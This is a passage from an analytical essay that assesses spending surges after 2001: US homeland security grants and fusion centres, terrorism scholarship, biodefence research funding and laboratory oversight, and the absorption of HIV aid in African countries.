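The best evidence for the grants comes from disasters unrelated to terrorism. When tornadoes struck Alabama in April 2011, three regional rescue teams, equipped and trained with the grants, began searching at once. Eddie Hicks, the emergency manager of Morgan County, said his officials had not needed outside help for the immediate search and rescue. California's emergency agency cited better rescues from fast-moving water. These benefits are real, but a few examples cannot show what $35 billion bought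 over the decade, or whether the same teams would have cost less under a programme designed for storms.

In a 2011 survey of 1,055 public service and safety professionals, 71% thought the country was better prepared for a terrorist attack than before 2001, but 88% thought the government allocated grants according to what was best for politicians. The department also cited the absence of a large attack, which is weak evidence for the same reason that a decade without a dam collapse is. Jenkins told Congress in 2008 that "we still know little" about how states had used the money to build capabilities or reduce risk. Three years later, GAO reported that the department still had no system for finding this out.

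### Fusion centres

Some of the grants paid for fusion centres, offices where state and local police share and analyse intelligence with federal agencies. There were 73 by 2011. A two-year inquiry by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, published in October 2012, found that the centres had threatened civil liberties and done little against terrorism (Los Angeles Times, *Anti-terror data centers criticized*, 2012).

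The investigators read 610 draft intelligence reports that federal officers at the centres had filed over 13 months in 2009 and 2010. The department had cancelled 188 of them, often because they contained nothing useful or risked breaking privacy rules. It published 386 unclassified reports, of which 94 had some connection to terrorism. The investigators found none that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to disrupt an active plot. They also found that the 55 televisions belonged to the fusion centre in San Diego, whose staff said they used them to watch the news, which they called "open-source monitoring".

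The department's estimates of its spending on the centres ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion, so nobody could calculate the cost per useful report.

Defenders reasonably objected that a count of intelligence reports misses other ways a fusion centre can help an investigation, such as checking a number plate or lending an analyst to the FBI. The department credited the centres with helping to uncover a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The subcommittee's parent committee denounced the inquiry and credited the centres with a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases", according to Dansky (2012), a critic of the centres at the American Civil Liberties Union. Still, producing intelligence was one of the centres' main purposes, and the inquiry is strong evidence that they did it badly in those 13 months. It is weaker evidence about their value to local police or their work in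 later years.

### Mueller and Stewart's cost-benefit test

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart asked how many attacks the whole expansion of homeland security would have to prevent to be worth its cost. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), they put the increase in annual spending since 2001 at $75 billion, of which the preparedness grants were a small part.

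Mueller and Stewart's test multiplies the number of attacks that would otherwise succeed each year by the loss from each attack and by the share of that loss the new measures prevent. They assumed that earlier security measures already removed half the risk and that the new ones removed another 45%. For an attack causing $100 million of damage, such as a successful version of the 2010 Times Square car bomb, the break-even number is $75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45), or 1,667 attacks a year, which is more than four a day.

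The answer depends heavily on the size of the attack. By the same formula, the spending breaks even at about 33 attacks a year if each costs $5 billion, and at five attacks every six years if each costs $200 billion, roughly the scale of 11 September. For a nuclear attack costing $5 trillion, the break-even rate is about one every 30 years. Someone who thought a nuclear attack was that likely could accept the arithmetic and still defend the spending. Mueller and Stewart thought officials focused on worst cases without asking how probable they were, which seems a fair criticism of a programme that treated every place as equally vulnerable.

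By the same test, the grants alone, at $3.3 billion a year, would pay for themselves if they completely prevented one $200 billion attack every 60 years. But most of the equipment was for responding to attacks, which can reduce only part of the loss. If better response cut the loss by 5%, or $10 billion, the grants would break even only if an attack on that scale happened every three years. Including the benefits in tornadoes and floods would strengthen the case for the grants, perhaps a great deal, but nobody had measured those benefits.

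### Did the grants replace local spending?

Mayer and Carafano (2007), in *After the 9/11 Act*, argued that the grants were largely replacing state and local money. Mayer had run the department's grants office, which gave the claim some weight. Their evidence was that state spending on homeland security had barely changed as a share of state budgets while federal spending rose sharply. They also cited a study finding that federal grants for hiring police had not led cities to spend more of their own money.

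Neither point establishes that grants supplanted state or local spending. If a state would have spent $10 million on security without a grant, and spends $10 million of its own money with one, the grant has added its full value. We can't tell from a flat line what the state would otherwise have spent. A grant can also fail to stimulate local spending without replacing any of it. Grants could replace city money for police salaries, which cities pay whether or not Washington helps, but few small towns would have bought chemical protection suits themselves.

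Grants are more likely to supplant local funds when they cover ordinary running costs. San Francisco used $3.3 million to pay police overtime and related costs during antiwar demonstrations in 2003, most of which it would presumably have had to pay anyway. State inspectors questioned the spending, but the city produced a letter from California's former homeland security chief authorising it. Pew Charitable Trusts reported that the grants had shielded law enforcement from the worst of the states' budget crises, which suggests that some of the money replaced local funds. But California officials warned that fusion centres would close if the grants ended. If so, the grants had paid for something the state would not have funded alone, and had also created a possible funding cliff.

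GAO found that the department did not collect the information needed to answer the question. Mayer and Carafano wanted recipients to contribute some of their own money, as private companies did for port security grants. A matching rule makes recipients think harder about what they want, but it would have left more money unspent in places like Tennessee, where poorer towns already struggled to raise their share.

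The grants continued after the alarm over 9/11 had faded. The federal government awarded over $55 billion in preparedness grants between 2002 and January 2024, according to GAO's *Homeland Security Grants*. By then, the main programme required recipients to spend 30% of their money on national priorities, which the Department of Homeland Security changed from year to year. The department added domestic extremism in 2021 and election security in 2022, and some recipients complained that they were not told enough about the changes.

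In 2025 the main programme was worth about $1 billion a year, and the Trump administration made support for immigration enforcement one of the programme's priorities. That September the department cut the awards of several states that limited their cooperation with immigration agents. The states sued, and a federal judge in Rhode Island blocked the cuts. A state that cannot predict its grant has good reason to buy equipment instead of hiring analysts or trainers, whose salaries it might have to cover itself the following year.

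### A small scholarly field fills with newcomers

Before 2001 terrorism research was a minor specialty with two main journals. Afterwards governments wanted advice, publishers wanted books, and scholars from many disciplines turned to the subject. *Are Counter-Terrorism Strategies Effective?* (2006), by Cynthia Lum, Leslie Kennedy and Alison Sherley, reviewed the literature. More than half of the journal articles it found from 1971 to 2003 had appeared in 2001 and 2002. Only seven of more than 20,000 publications of all kinds contained even a moderately rigorous evaluation of a counterterrorism programme, although governments were spending tens of billions of dollars a year on such programmes.

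Writers could respond so fast because an article on terrorism needs no laboratory, and it needs no fieldwork if the author relies on newspapers and other people's books. Interviewing militants or obtaining court and intelligence files takes much longer. Money could attract authors within months, but the main limit on research was access to evidence.

Terrorism research had few regular contributors even before the surge. The psychologist Andrew Silke reviewed the field's main journals of the 1990s in *The Devil You Know* (2001) and in later work. He found that more than 80% of the articles came from people who wrote for those journals only once in the decade, and that about the same share of research relied wholly or mainly on published material such as books and news reports. A field made up mostly of one-time authors has few people who remember which ideas have failed and few experienced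 reviewers or mentors, though such authors may bring useful methods from economics or psychology.

In *Disciplining Terror* (2013), the sociologist Lisa Stampnitzky argues that terrorism experts never gained the control over who may join their profession that physicians and physicists largely have. Academics, former officials, consultants and journalists could all call themselves terrorism experts, and governments and television producers helped decide who was accepted as one. Of the nearly 1,800 people she counted speaking at terrorism conferences between 1972 and 2001, 84% appeared only once.

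If Stampnitzky is right, the field could not easily respond to a surge by raising its standards. Cohen and Levinthal's argument suggests that funders new to the subject were also badly placed to raise them. Turnover of authors was already high in the counts from before 2001, so the surge cannot have caused it, but the surge made the field much larger without fixing the problem.

Marc Sageman, a psychiatrist and former CIA officer, made the best-known complaint about the results in *The Stagnation in Terrorism Research* (2014). He argued that after a decade of government funding and thousands of newcomers, researchers were no closer to knowing what leads a person to political violence. He blamed governments for paying academics while keeping the necessary evidence secret. Academics lacked data to apply their methods to, and the intelligence analysts who had the data lacked rigorous methods.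 More grants would not have solved this problem, but releasing files might have.

*Terrorism and Political Violence*, which published the article, also printed replies. Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, who study the psychology of radicalisation, listed things they thought researchers had learned since 2001. One was that radical opinions and radical actions need separate explanations, because most people with extreme views never act on them. David Schanzer, who directed a research centre on terrorism, agreed with Sageman that government secrecy was an obstacle but doubted that anyone could solve the problem of political violence in the way Sageman wanted.

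The replies make a persuasive case that Sageman judged the whole field by a question that may have no general answer. Learning that terrorists follow many different paths is some progress, since it gives police a reason not to rely on a single profile. But the replies do not show that the new knowledge was worth the money spent on it, or that it needed so many new authors.

Later counts are more favorable to the field. In *Research on Terrorism, 2007–2016* (2018), Bart Schuurman examined all 3,442 articles that nine terrorism journals published in those years. The use of primary data, such as interviews and court records, had risen considerably and was still rising, and researchers relied much less on literature reviews. Most authors still contributed only once, and most still worked alone. Better data do not guarantee better conclusions, but critics had complained about the shortage of primary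 data for decades.

The timing fits a surge that built capacity slowly. Doctoral students who chose the subject after 2001 would have begun publishing in large numbers only towards the end of the decade. Some of the money also paid for resources that other researchers could share. In 2005 the Department of Homeland Security gave the University of Maryland $12 million over three years for a research centre called START, which developed the Global Terrorism Database, a public record of attacks since 1970. Scholars without security clearance or contacts among militants could now test claims against tens of thousands of incidents. Such data need upkeep long after public alarm has faded, but in 2025 the department cancelled its funding for a START project that tracked terrorism and targeted violence in the United States.

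## Biodefence research after the anthrax letters of 2001

In September and October 2001, letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people in the United States and killed five of them. Federal spending on civilian biodefence, meaning protection against the deliberate spread of disease, rose from $414 million in 2001 to about $7.6 billion in 2005. Newcomers to anthrax research, unlike those entering terrorism research, needed a secure laboratory, a background check and enough practice to work safely.

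### Who could do the work

Most of the research money went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of the NIH that studies infections. It spent $33 million on biodefence in 2000. In 2003 it received about $1.16 billion, and the NIH received another $371 million for biodefence buildings, according to NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005). Funding then stayed at or slightly above $1.6 billion a year. Birmingham (2003) pointed out in *The growing pains of biodefense* that AIDS research had taken over twenty years to reach a budget of that size.

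Few scientists had relevant experience. Ariella Rosengard of the University of Pennsylvania was one of only two researchers in the country known to have worked on a true smallpox protein before the attacks, and NIAID rejected her application. She suspected that the reviewers had not understood the work. As a rejected applicant she was not impartial, but a field with two specialists must rely mostly on reviewers from outside it. Alfred Sommer, the dean of a leading school of public health, told Birmingham that the money would attract many people who would contribute little and drop out, along with some bright ones who would stay.

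NIAID tried to pool the experience that did exist. It asked panels of experts what to study and set up eight regional research centres, an approach it used again for antiviral centres in 2022. The centre led from Galveston, Texas, brought together 22 institutions in five states. Its director said they had "hundreds of person-years" of experience with the most dangerous microbes.

Ordinary research grants made up $477 million (30%) of NIAID's $1.6 billion in biodefence spending in 2004, compared with 62% of its other spending. Much of the rest went to buildings, regional centres and contracts to develop vaccines. A shortage of academic scientists therefore limited only part of the programme.

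The scientists who did get money published more papers, but at a much higher cost per paper. *Pathogen Security* summarises a study by Dias and colleagues that compared publications with funding before and after 2002. Anthrax papers per $1 million fell from 17 to 3, and Ebola papers from 14 to 6. Papers on *Klebsiella*, a common bacterium outside the new security rules, also fell, from 26 to 17 per $1 million. If costs rose as much across microbiology as they did for *Klebsiella*, the cost of an anthrax paper almost quadrupled relative to the rest of the field, while the cost of an Ebola paper rose by about half. These figures are rough because papers appear years after the money that paid for them, and some of the new money was for developing products.

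### The microbiologists' letter

In March 2005, 758 scientists argued in an open letter to the NIH director that biodefence was drawing money and scientists away from more important research (Altman, Bassler and colleagues, *An open letter to Elias Zerhouni*). All had received NIH grants in bacteriology or mycology or helped to award them. Another 77 scientists from the NIH's own laboratories soon joined the criticism, according to Miller's *NIH scientists criticize agency*.

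Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, had organised the letter and compiled its figures. He searched a public database of NIH projects for grants that mentioned particular microbes, and compared awards from 1996 to 2000 with awards from 2001 to January 2005. The last column below adjusts for the different lengths of the two periods.

| Subject of grant | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change in total | Change per year |
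|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority bioweapons agents | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many | 17 times as many |
| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 | −27% | −16% |
| Harmless or well-studied "model" microbes | 490 | 289 | −41% | −32% |

Bonnie Bassler, one of the signatories, contrasted the five anthrax deaths with the vast numbers who die of malaria, cholera and other infections. Carol Gross, quoted by UCSF, still had grants but said that many excellent scientists did not and that young people found it very hard to enter the field.

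NIAID replied that the money was additional. The Bush administration had already decided to spend it on biodefence, and if the NIH had turned it down, the Department of Defense or the Department of Homeland Security would have received it. Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, argued that those departments would have spent it without the NIH's scientists or its usual reviews, according to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*.

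NIAID also said that the counts were misleading. It objected that the second period was eight months shorter, which is true but explains less than half of each decline, and that a grant can mention plague without studying it. Its more serious objection was that the counts covered only four of the panels that reviewed bacteriology proposals, while the number of panels reviewing grants on bacterial physiology had risen from 21 to 30. A grant that moved to a panel outside those four would have been counted as a loss.

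### Was the money additional?

Between 2000 and 2005, NIAID's non-biodefence budget grew by 52% and the NIH's by 50%. NIAID therefore did not pay for biodefence by shrinking the rest of its programme.

These figures cannot show what Congress would have done without the anthrax letters. Congress was in the last stage of doubling the NIH budget, and the 2003 total included biodefence. Other research missed out on as much as $1.5 billion a year if Congress would have reached the same total anyway, but on nothing if Fauci was right about the other departments. Fauci's version seems closer to the truth, because Congress was increasing biodefence spending across the government.

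In at least one case, biodefence took money from other research. In 2003 the White House budget office told NIAID to secure stocks of a new anthrax vaccine. Congress then removed the money for the purchase from NIAID's budget, because it thought the NIH should not be buying medicines. Fauci called the order "an unfunded mandate". NIAID found $233 million over two years, and Fauci told Birmingham that half of the first year's share would come from AIDS and other research outside biodefence. To free the money, NIAID cut six months from new grants, including those for biodefence, so a four-year award lasted three and a half years. Two years later, NIAID wrote that biodefence funds "did not and will not divert resources" from other infectious diseases. The vaccine purchase is an exception to that claim, though a small one relative to a budget of $3.6 billion.

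Figures from the NIH (2005) allow a more direct test of the objection about panels, since they track the four standing panels in Ebright's analysis and the temporary panels attached to them.

| | 2000 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awards through standing panels | 222 | 225 | 144 | 119 |
| Awards through temporary panels | 54 | 39 | 197 | 123 |
| All awards | 276 | 264 | 341 | 242 |
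| Share of applications funded | 32% | 36% | 35% | 25% |

Awards through the standing panels fell by 46% between 2000 and 2004, but awards through the standing and temporary panels together fell by only 12%, from 276 to 242. NIAID was therefore right that counting only the standing panels would greatly exaggerate the decline. However, the 2004 total probably included many more biodefence grants than the 2000 total, in which case awards for other bacteriology through these panels would have fallen by more than 12%. Some of the other bacteriology grants may have moved to panels outside the table.

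The timing of the fall suggests that the end of the doubling of the NIH's budget was a cause. A different NIH institute, the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, paid for much of the basic research on model bacteria. It awarded between 82 and 94 grants a year through these panels until 2003, when the biodefence money was already flowing, and 71 in 2004, the first year after the doubling. About 95% of the NIH's biodefence money went to NIAID, so biodefence spending can't have directly reduced the other institute's budget. The NIH acknowledged a decline in bacteriology grants and blamed the end of the doubling.

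The two sides also classified microbes differently. The letter listed tuberculosis and infections with *Salmonella* and *Shigella* among diseases of high public health importance, but NIAID was funding some research on all three with biodefence money. Its spending on *Salmonella* rose by 270% between 2000 and 2004, and on *Shigella* by 560%. NIAID had also moved existing anthrax and plague projects into the biodefence budget in 2003, which freed general microbiology money for other subjects. NIAID said its non-biodefence research had grown, but it counted research on AIDS, asthma and allergies, so the growth is weak evidence about scientists who studied ordinary bacteria. Even by that broad measure, the number of non-biodefence grants fell from 3,478 in 2003 to an estimated 3,280 in 2005, though it was still higher than in 2000. NIAID attributed the fall to the rising cost of each grant.

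The letter's complaint about people is better supported than its complaint about money. Even if all the biodefence money was additional, it could still draw scientists away from other work. Patricia Kiley, a young microbiologist who studied how bacteria sense oxygen, was considering whether to move into biodefence, according to Science's *Has biodefense gone overboard?*. NIAID's success rates for 2004 imply that about a quarter of its grant applications were for biodefence, which had been a tiny specialty four years earlier.

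NIAID did not deny that researchers were changing subjects, but replied that they would still be adding to knowledge of infectious disease. Much of their work concerned features that many bacteria share, so the displacement was less harmful than if they had left microbiology. How much less depends on what they would otherwise have discovered, and neither side had evidence about that. Biodefence was not an easy route to a grant either, since 25.9% of biodefence applications succeeded, compared with 23.5% of the others.

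### More laboratories, hardly any more inspectors

Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes follow one of four biosafety levels. Level 4 is for microbes such as Ebola, and level 3 is for the riskier work with anthrax. For most of the previous fifty years, only two organisations in the United States had run level 4 laboratories. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) counted seven in operation and projected 13 once those being built or planned had opened. The number of level 3 laboratories grew faster. The table covers those registered with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to work with regulated microbes and toxins.

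| | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations with level 3 laboratories | 150 | 242 |
| Level 3 laboratories | 415 | 1,362 |
| People cleared for access | 8,335 | 10,365 |
| Inspectors | 25 | 28 |
| Oversight budget | $14.2 million | $12.1 million |

In 2004 there were about 17 laboratories for every inspector, and by 2008 there were 49. The number of people with clearance, including maintenance and security staff, rose by only a quarter. It is easier to buy buildings than to hire experienced workers, so many of the new laboratories may have been thinly staffed. The numbers are imprecise, though, because one organisation may count a suite of rooms as one laboratory while another counts each room.

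None of the 12 federal agencies GAO asked knew how many level 3 and level 4 laboratories the country had, and none was responsible for finding out. Laboratories had to register only if they held regulated microbes, so the CDC could not count the others. Several agencies had paid for construction out of separate budgets, each judging its own needs. After more than seven years, GAO could find no estimate of how many laboratories the country needed, which it thought was understandable in an emergency but hard to excuse for so long. Britain, by contrast, required new high-containment laboratories to notify a national regulator before starting work.

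Without a total, nobody could calculate the combined risk. If each laboratory had a one in 500 chance of a serious accident in a year, the country would expect one about every 14 months with 415 laboratories and about every four months with 1,362. GAO found that nobody knew whether the risk per laboratory was higher at new sites, where staff have less experience, or lower, because newer buildings have better equipment. There were no national standards for training the workers, and nobody had evaluated whether oversight had suffered as the inspectors' workload grew.

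More laboratories also meant more people with access to dangerous microbes. In August 2008 the FBI alleged that a scientist at the Army's own biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters, acting alone. If the FBI was right, the programme was creating more of the kind of workplace the attack had come from. *Biodefense Research* (Casadevall, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2008), an editorial responding to the allegation, defended the work and urged the country to keep its scientific lead. The research can still be worthwhile if an insider committed the crime, but it needs better supervision. Supervision had not kept up with the expansion. In 2014, after incidents at the CDC that may have exposed staff to anthrax, GAO was still calling for national standards and a national strategy, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*.

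### The anthrax vaccine contract

Congress created Project BioShield to bring drug companies into biodefence. Few private customers want an anthrax vaccine, so Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to let the government commit to buying vaccines and drugs still in development. GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007) examined the first big contract, which the Department of Health and Human Services signed in November 2004 with VaxGen, a small biotechnology company. VaxGen agreed to supply 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine for $877.5 million, with the first 25 million due within two years.

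VaxGen had not finished testing whether the vaccine stayed stable in storage, and was at least a year from completing the second of the usual three phases of human trials. At the time, an official at the department put the chance of success at 80% to 90%, while a senior VaxGen official put it at 10% to 15%. Industry experts later told GAO that a vaccine at that stage usually had about a 30% chance and needed another five to eight years.

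VaxGen signed anyway, hoping the department would be flexible about the deadline. In May 2006 the department extended it by two years. But VaxGen never had more than 120 employees, and some of its most important scientists left while it struggled with the stability problem. A large manufacturer might have put a whole division on it. In November the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped VaxGen from starting its next trial because the stability data were inadequate, and in December the government cancelled the contract.

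Because BioShield paid only on delivery, the government could cancel without paying for the missing doses. An absorption rate would show $877.5 million unspent, but leaving it unspent was better than spending it. The greater loss was time. NIAID had been paying VaxGen and a British company, Avecia, to develop rival vaccines step by step. After the BioShield contract, NIAID cancelled some of VaxGen's later development work to pay for earlier steps that were going badly.

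NIAID's original plan to back several companies made more sense. If each of three companies has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. A promise to buy also doesn't pay for the years before a product exists, when a small company is most likely to run out of money. In December 2006 Congress allowed the government to pay up to half of a BioShield contract as the company reached agreed milestones. The new Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) could also pay directly for late-stage development.

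Meanwhile, the government stockpiled an older, licensed anthrax vaccine. Doses worth more than $12 million had expired by 2007, and GAO warned that losses could exceed $100 million a year. The armed forces were giving troops the same vaccine and could have used the oldest doses first, but the health and defence departments had not agreed on how to share their stocks.

### What later outbreaks drew on

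Critics doubted that the threat justified the expense. The Strategic Studies Institute, an Army research centre, complained in a foreword that the government had appropriated almost $30 billion within four years with virtually no analysis of the threat. In a letter reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Balancing Public Health and Bioterrorism Defenses* (2005), David Fidler worried about a "biosecurity industry" that would have to keep fears high to keep its money. Defenders answered that the same laboratories and drugs would help against natural epidemics, and several later outbreaks support their argument.

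State public health departments expanded early, from 69 level 3 laboratories in 2001 to 139 in 2003, and by 2009 every state had at least one that could help identify a dangerous microbe. NIAID's level 4 laboratory in Hamilton, Montana, opened during the surge. When Covid-19 arrived, scientists at the Montana site were able to test the drug remdesivir and the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine in monkeys within months because the building, animals and trained staff were already there.

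The law that created Project BioShield also let the FDA authorise unapproved products in an emergency. Confusion over what data authorisation required was one of VaxGen's problems, but by 2020 the FDA had used the procedure in several outbreaks. Americans received their first Covid vaccines under it. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* describes how South Korea arrived at a similar procedure by a different route. The United States might therefore have eventually adopted one without the anthrax letters.

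BARDA helped pay for Regeneron's antibody treatment for Ebola. In a trial during the outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, about a third of the patients who received it died, compared with about half of those given an older antibody treatment. This is probably the clearest example of biodefence money saving lives from a natural disease.

The smallpox programme had mixed results. American biodefence money helped a Danish company, Bavarian Nordic, develop a safer smallpox vaccine, which the FDA licensed in 2019 for smallpox and the related disease mpox. When mpox spread in 2022, American clinics gave more than a million doses, but the vaccine ran short in the first months because the government had let nearly all of the roughly 20 million doses it once held expire. The government had also paid for a smallpox drug, tecovirimat. Doctors gave it to thousands of mpox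 patients, but trials later found that it did not heal mpox sores any faster than a placebo.

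## HIV money in poor countries after 2001

The surge in HIV money went to countries with few doctors and small health ministries, whereas biodefence money went mostly to a country that already had thousands of laboratories. HIV destroys the immune system over several years, and AIDS is the final stage. Since 1996, combinations of antiretroviral drugs had kept patients alive in rich countries, but in 2001 hardly anyone in sub-Saharan Africa could get them. Patients must take the drugs for life, so a donor who pays for treatment takes on a cost that lasts for decades.

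Spending on HIV in low- and middle-income countries rose from $2.1 billion in 2001 to $6.1 billion in 2004 and an estimated $8.9 billion in 2006. These totals include money from governments and patients as well as donors. UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV, thought the 2006 response needed $14.9 billion, so campaigners saw a shortage of money while ministries struggled to spend what they had. In the 2005 fiscal year, the three largest HIV funders made $130 million available to Ethiopia, where the government's entire health budget had been $113 million two years earlier.

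### Three routes for the money

| | World Bank | Global Fund | PEPFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 2000 | 2002 | 2003 |
| Usual first recipient | National AIDS council | Ministry or other government body | Charities, universities and contractors |
| Length of commitment | Three to five years | Two years, then up to three more | One year |
| HIV money paid out in 2005 | $228 million (African programme) | $607 million | $2.19 billion |

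The World Bank's Multi-Country AIDS Program paid money in advance into accounts held by national AIDS councils, which coordinated the response across ministries. The Bank transferred money within 15 days of approving a request. Delays came later, when new and inexperienced councils had to pass the money on to ministries, districts and local charities. The programme paid out only $8.8 million in its first year, to two countries, but by 2005 it was paying 30.

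The Global Fund had no staff in the countries it supported. A committee of officials, charities and donors in each country wrote a proposal, an accounting firm checked the main recipient's finances, and the Fund then paid in instalments as the recipient reported progress. This process could delay the first payment, and government purchasing rules could delay later spending. Uganda signed a two-year, $36 million grant in June 2003. After 20 months, it had spent 26% of the money and bought none of the 35 million condoms it had planned to buy. In August 2005 the Fund suspended its grants to Uganda because auditors had found serious mismanagement.

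Ethiopia began slowly too. Its HIV office planned to spend $21.3 million in six months but had spent only half of that after nine. It then handed purchasing over to UNICEF and improved its own administration. Eighteen months into the grant, it had spent $34.4 million of the $40.4 million it had received. Purchasing was evidently the main constraint on spending, and Ethiopia could hire another organization to do it.

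PEPFAR, the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief, was a five-year, $15 billion American programme that concentrated on 15 countries. The US government already had HIV programmes in 14 of them, so PEPFAR could expand existing agreements with organisations that knew the government's accounting rules. In Ethiopia it funded 36 recipients in 2005. Most delays occurred in Washington, where Congress approved the money a year at a time. In 2004 American agencies committed 78% of PEPFAR's money in the second half of the fiscal year, so recipients could not spend much of it until the next fiscal year.

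Together the three funders committed $2.9 billion in 2004 and paid out $1.3 billion. In 2005 they committed $3.8 billion and paid out $3.1 billion. PEPFAR accounted for most of the increase in payments. It avoided the shortage of government administrators by relying mainly on administrators employed by other organisations. This was sensible in an emergency, but it gave ministries less practice at running the programmes.

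Officials also had to divide their time among the three routes. One donor representative in Mozambique said in 2003 that the previous year's work had included seven months on the Global Fund, eight on the Clinton Foundation and three on the World Bank programme. The total exceeds 12 months, presumably because some of the work overlapped.

### Why poorer countries received their grants faster

Sceptics expected the poorest countries to have the most trouble using the money. Lu and colleagues (2006) tested this on 265 Global Fund grants in 86 countries, using the Fund's public payment records from 2003 to 2005. They examined how the speed of payment varied with the grant's size and starting date, the type of recipient, the accounting firm, and the country's income, health system and political stability. They used a random-effects regression, which takes repeated observations of each grant and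 treats unrecorded differences between grants as random, and checked the results with other methods.

Large grants were paid out more slowly, and private recipients received their money faster than governments did (summarized in Cohen, Singh and O'Brien, 2008, *Predicting Global Fund grant disbursements for procurement of artemisinin-based combination therapies*). Payment also tended to be faster in politically stable countries, in poorer countries and, among countries with similar incomes, in those with less developed health systems. Lu and colleagues concluded that donors could concentrate aid on poor countries, especially stable ones, without exceeding their absorptive capacity.

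Their result counts against the idea that a country must become richer before it can use health aid. A likely explanation is that countries with very little treatment still had many obvious things to buy, which put them near the start of Adler's curve of falling returns. However, the sample included only countries that had written a successful proposal and signed a grant, which excluded those that could not. Random effects also do not remove lasting differences between countries that are related to income. For example, poor countries may have had more foreign advisers helping with the paperwork.

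GAO's *Global Health* (2005), by contrast, analysed 130 grants and found no significant link between the share of a grant paid out and its size, the disease or the type of recipient. It had half as many grants and left the first payment out of its statistical model, so it could easily have missed modest effects.

Fast payment does not show that a recipient spent the money or spent it well. GAO found that the Global Fund had paid some recipients who reported meeting few of their targets, without documenting why. The Fund had also approved $297 million for a six-year HIV grant to Ethiopia and paid out 60% of it by mid-2011, two and a half years into the grant. According to *Tracking Global Fund HIV/AIDS resources used for sexual and reproductive health service integration*, the recipient had spent only 17% of the money it received, or about 10% of the approved amount.

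Radelet and Siddiqi (2007) came closer to measuring results by studying the scores that the Global Fund gave to the first 140 grants it evaluated. Poorer countries again scored better, after allowing for other factors. Countries with more doctors and higher immunisation rates also scored better, whereas Lu and colleagues had found faster payments to countries with weaker health systems. These findings can both be true, because a country with few clinics can quickly receive money for drugs and vehicles and still lack the staff to treat many patients.

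Before allowing for other factors, 22% of grants in the poorest group of countries received the top rating, compared with 44% in the richest group, among 892 grants that came up for renewal by 2014. This unadjusted gap matters to donors because a donor planning a programme in Chad, for example, has to work with the number of doctors the country has.

*Making Performance-Based Funding Work for Health* reported that 75% of the Global Fund's country programmes had reached their targets, and that the programmes were treating 1.1 million people for HIV. The 75% is weak evidence in the Fund's favour because countries proposed their own targets, but the number of patients is stronger evidence.

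### Spending in West and Central Africa

*Grant implementation in Western and Central Africa (WCA)* (2019), a review by the Global Fund's inspector general, found that the region, excluding Nigeria, spent 77% of its grants from 2014 to 2017. The rest of Africa spent 74% and the world 71%. Within the region, spending ranged from 28% in Mauritania to 97% in Côte d'Ivoire. West and Central Africa nevertheless had a reputation for leaving grants unspent. In 2015 eleven countries there spent 67% of their Global Fund money, according to Aidspan.

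The table sets each country's absorption beside a measure of HIV care from the same review.

| Country | Share of grants spent, 2014–2017 | Pregnant women with HIV receiving drugs to protect their babies, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Côte d'Ivoire | 97% | 70% |
| Senegal | 94% | 53% |
| Burkina Faso | 93% | 92% |
| Niger | 69% | 43% |
| Sierra Leone | 54% | 89% |
| Liberia | 42% | 86% |
| Guinea | 33% | 38% |
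| Mauritania | 28% | 12% |

Sierra Leone and Liberia, both disrupted by an Ebola epidemic, spent about half of their grants and reached nearly nine in ten pregnant women with HIV. Senegal spent almost all of its grants and reached about half. The comparison is rough because the spending also covers tuberculosis and malaria, and other donors paid for some of the care. Still, absorption, the share of grant money spent, was a poor guide to which of these countries was protecting babies. The region as a whole had a higher absorption rate than the rest of Africa, but 46% of its people with HIV were on treatment in 2017, compared with 61% in the rest of Africa.

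Some of the delay came from the Global Fund's own procedures. Grants took an average of 7.7 months to go from application to approval, but Chad's took 15.1. Recipients then had to sign contracts with the organisations that would do the work, which took 21 months in Mali. A three-year grant could lose a third of its time this way. The Fund had promised simpler rules for countries with wars or weak governments, yet grants in those countries had an average of 31 work-plan measures to track, compared with 14 elsewhere in the region. A regular progress report had more than 400 boxes.

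Burkina Faso fixed such problems quickly. After a workshop in November 2015, its officials drew up detailed plans to remove each obstacle, and absorption rose from 67% for 2012–2015 to 94% by the end of 2017 (Garmaise 2018, *A success story*). After the inspector general's review, other countries wrote joint plans with their partners and trained health ministry accountants, according to the African Constituency Bureau's *23 countries in the West and Central Africa constituency*.

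*Key Meeting in Dakar* (Hakizinka and Essie, 2024) reports that the region's absorption rate was 75% by the end of 2022, up five percentage points from the previous period. This is not directly comparable with the inspector general's 77%. The Global Fund reported a worldwide rate of 85% for grants that began around 2020.

Buying more goods is an easy way to raise absorption. Ithibu (2019), in *Challenges at Global Fund Secretariat and implementer levels found to impede grant absorption*, reported that countries spent 89% of the HIV money budgeted for drugs and other supplies, but 72% of the money for activities such as training and outreach. PATH (2020) found that absorption was particularly low for work with groups at high risk of HIV and for strengthening health systems. A strict spending target therefore rewards a country for ordering drugs. Ordering drugs is often a good use of HIV money,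 but it does little to find the people who need them.

### Did HIV money displace other health work?

Critics of the surge worried less that money would go unspent than that spending it would draw resources away from elsewhere. The evidence on these possible losses differs a good deal between aid, services, staff and governments' own budgets.

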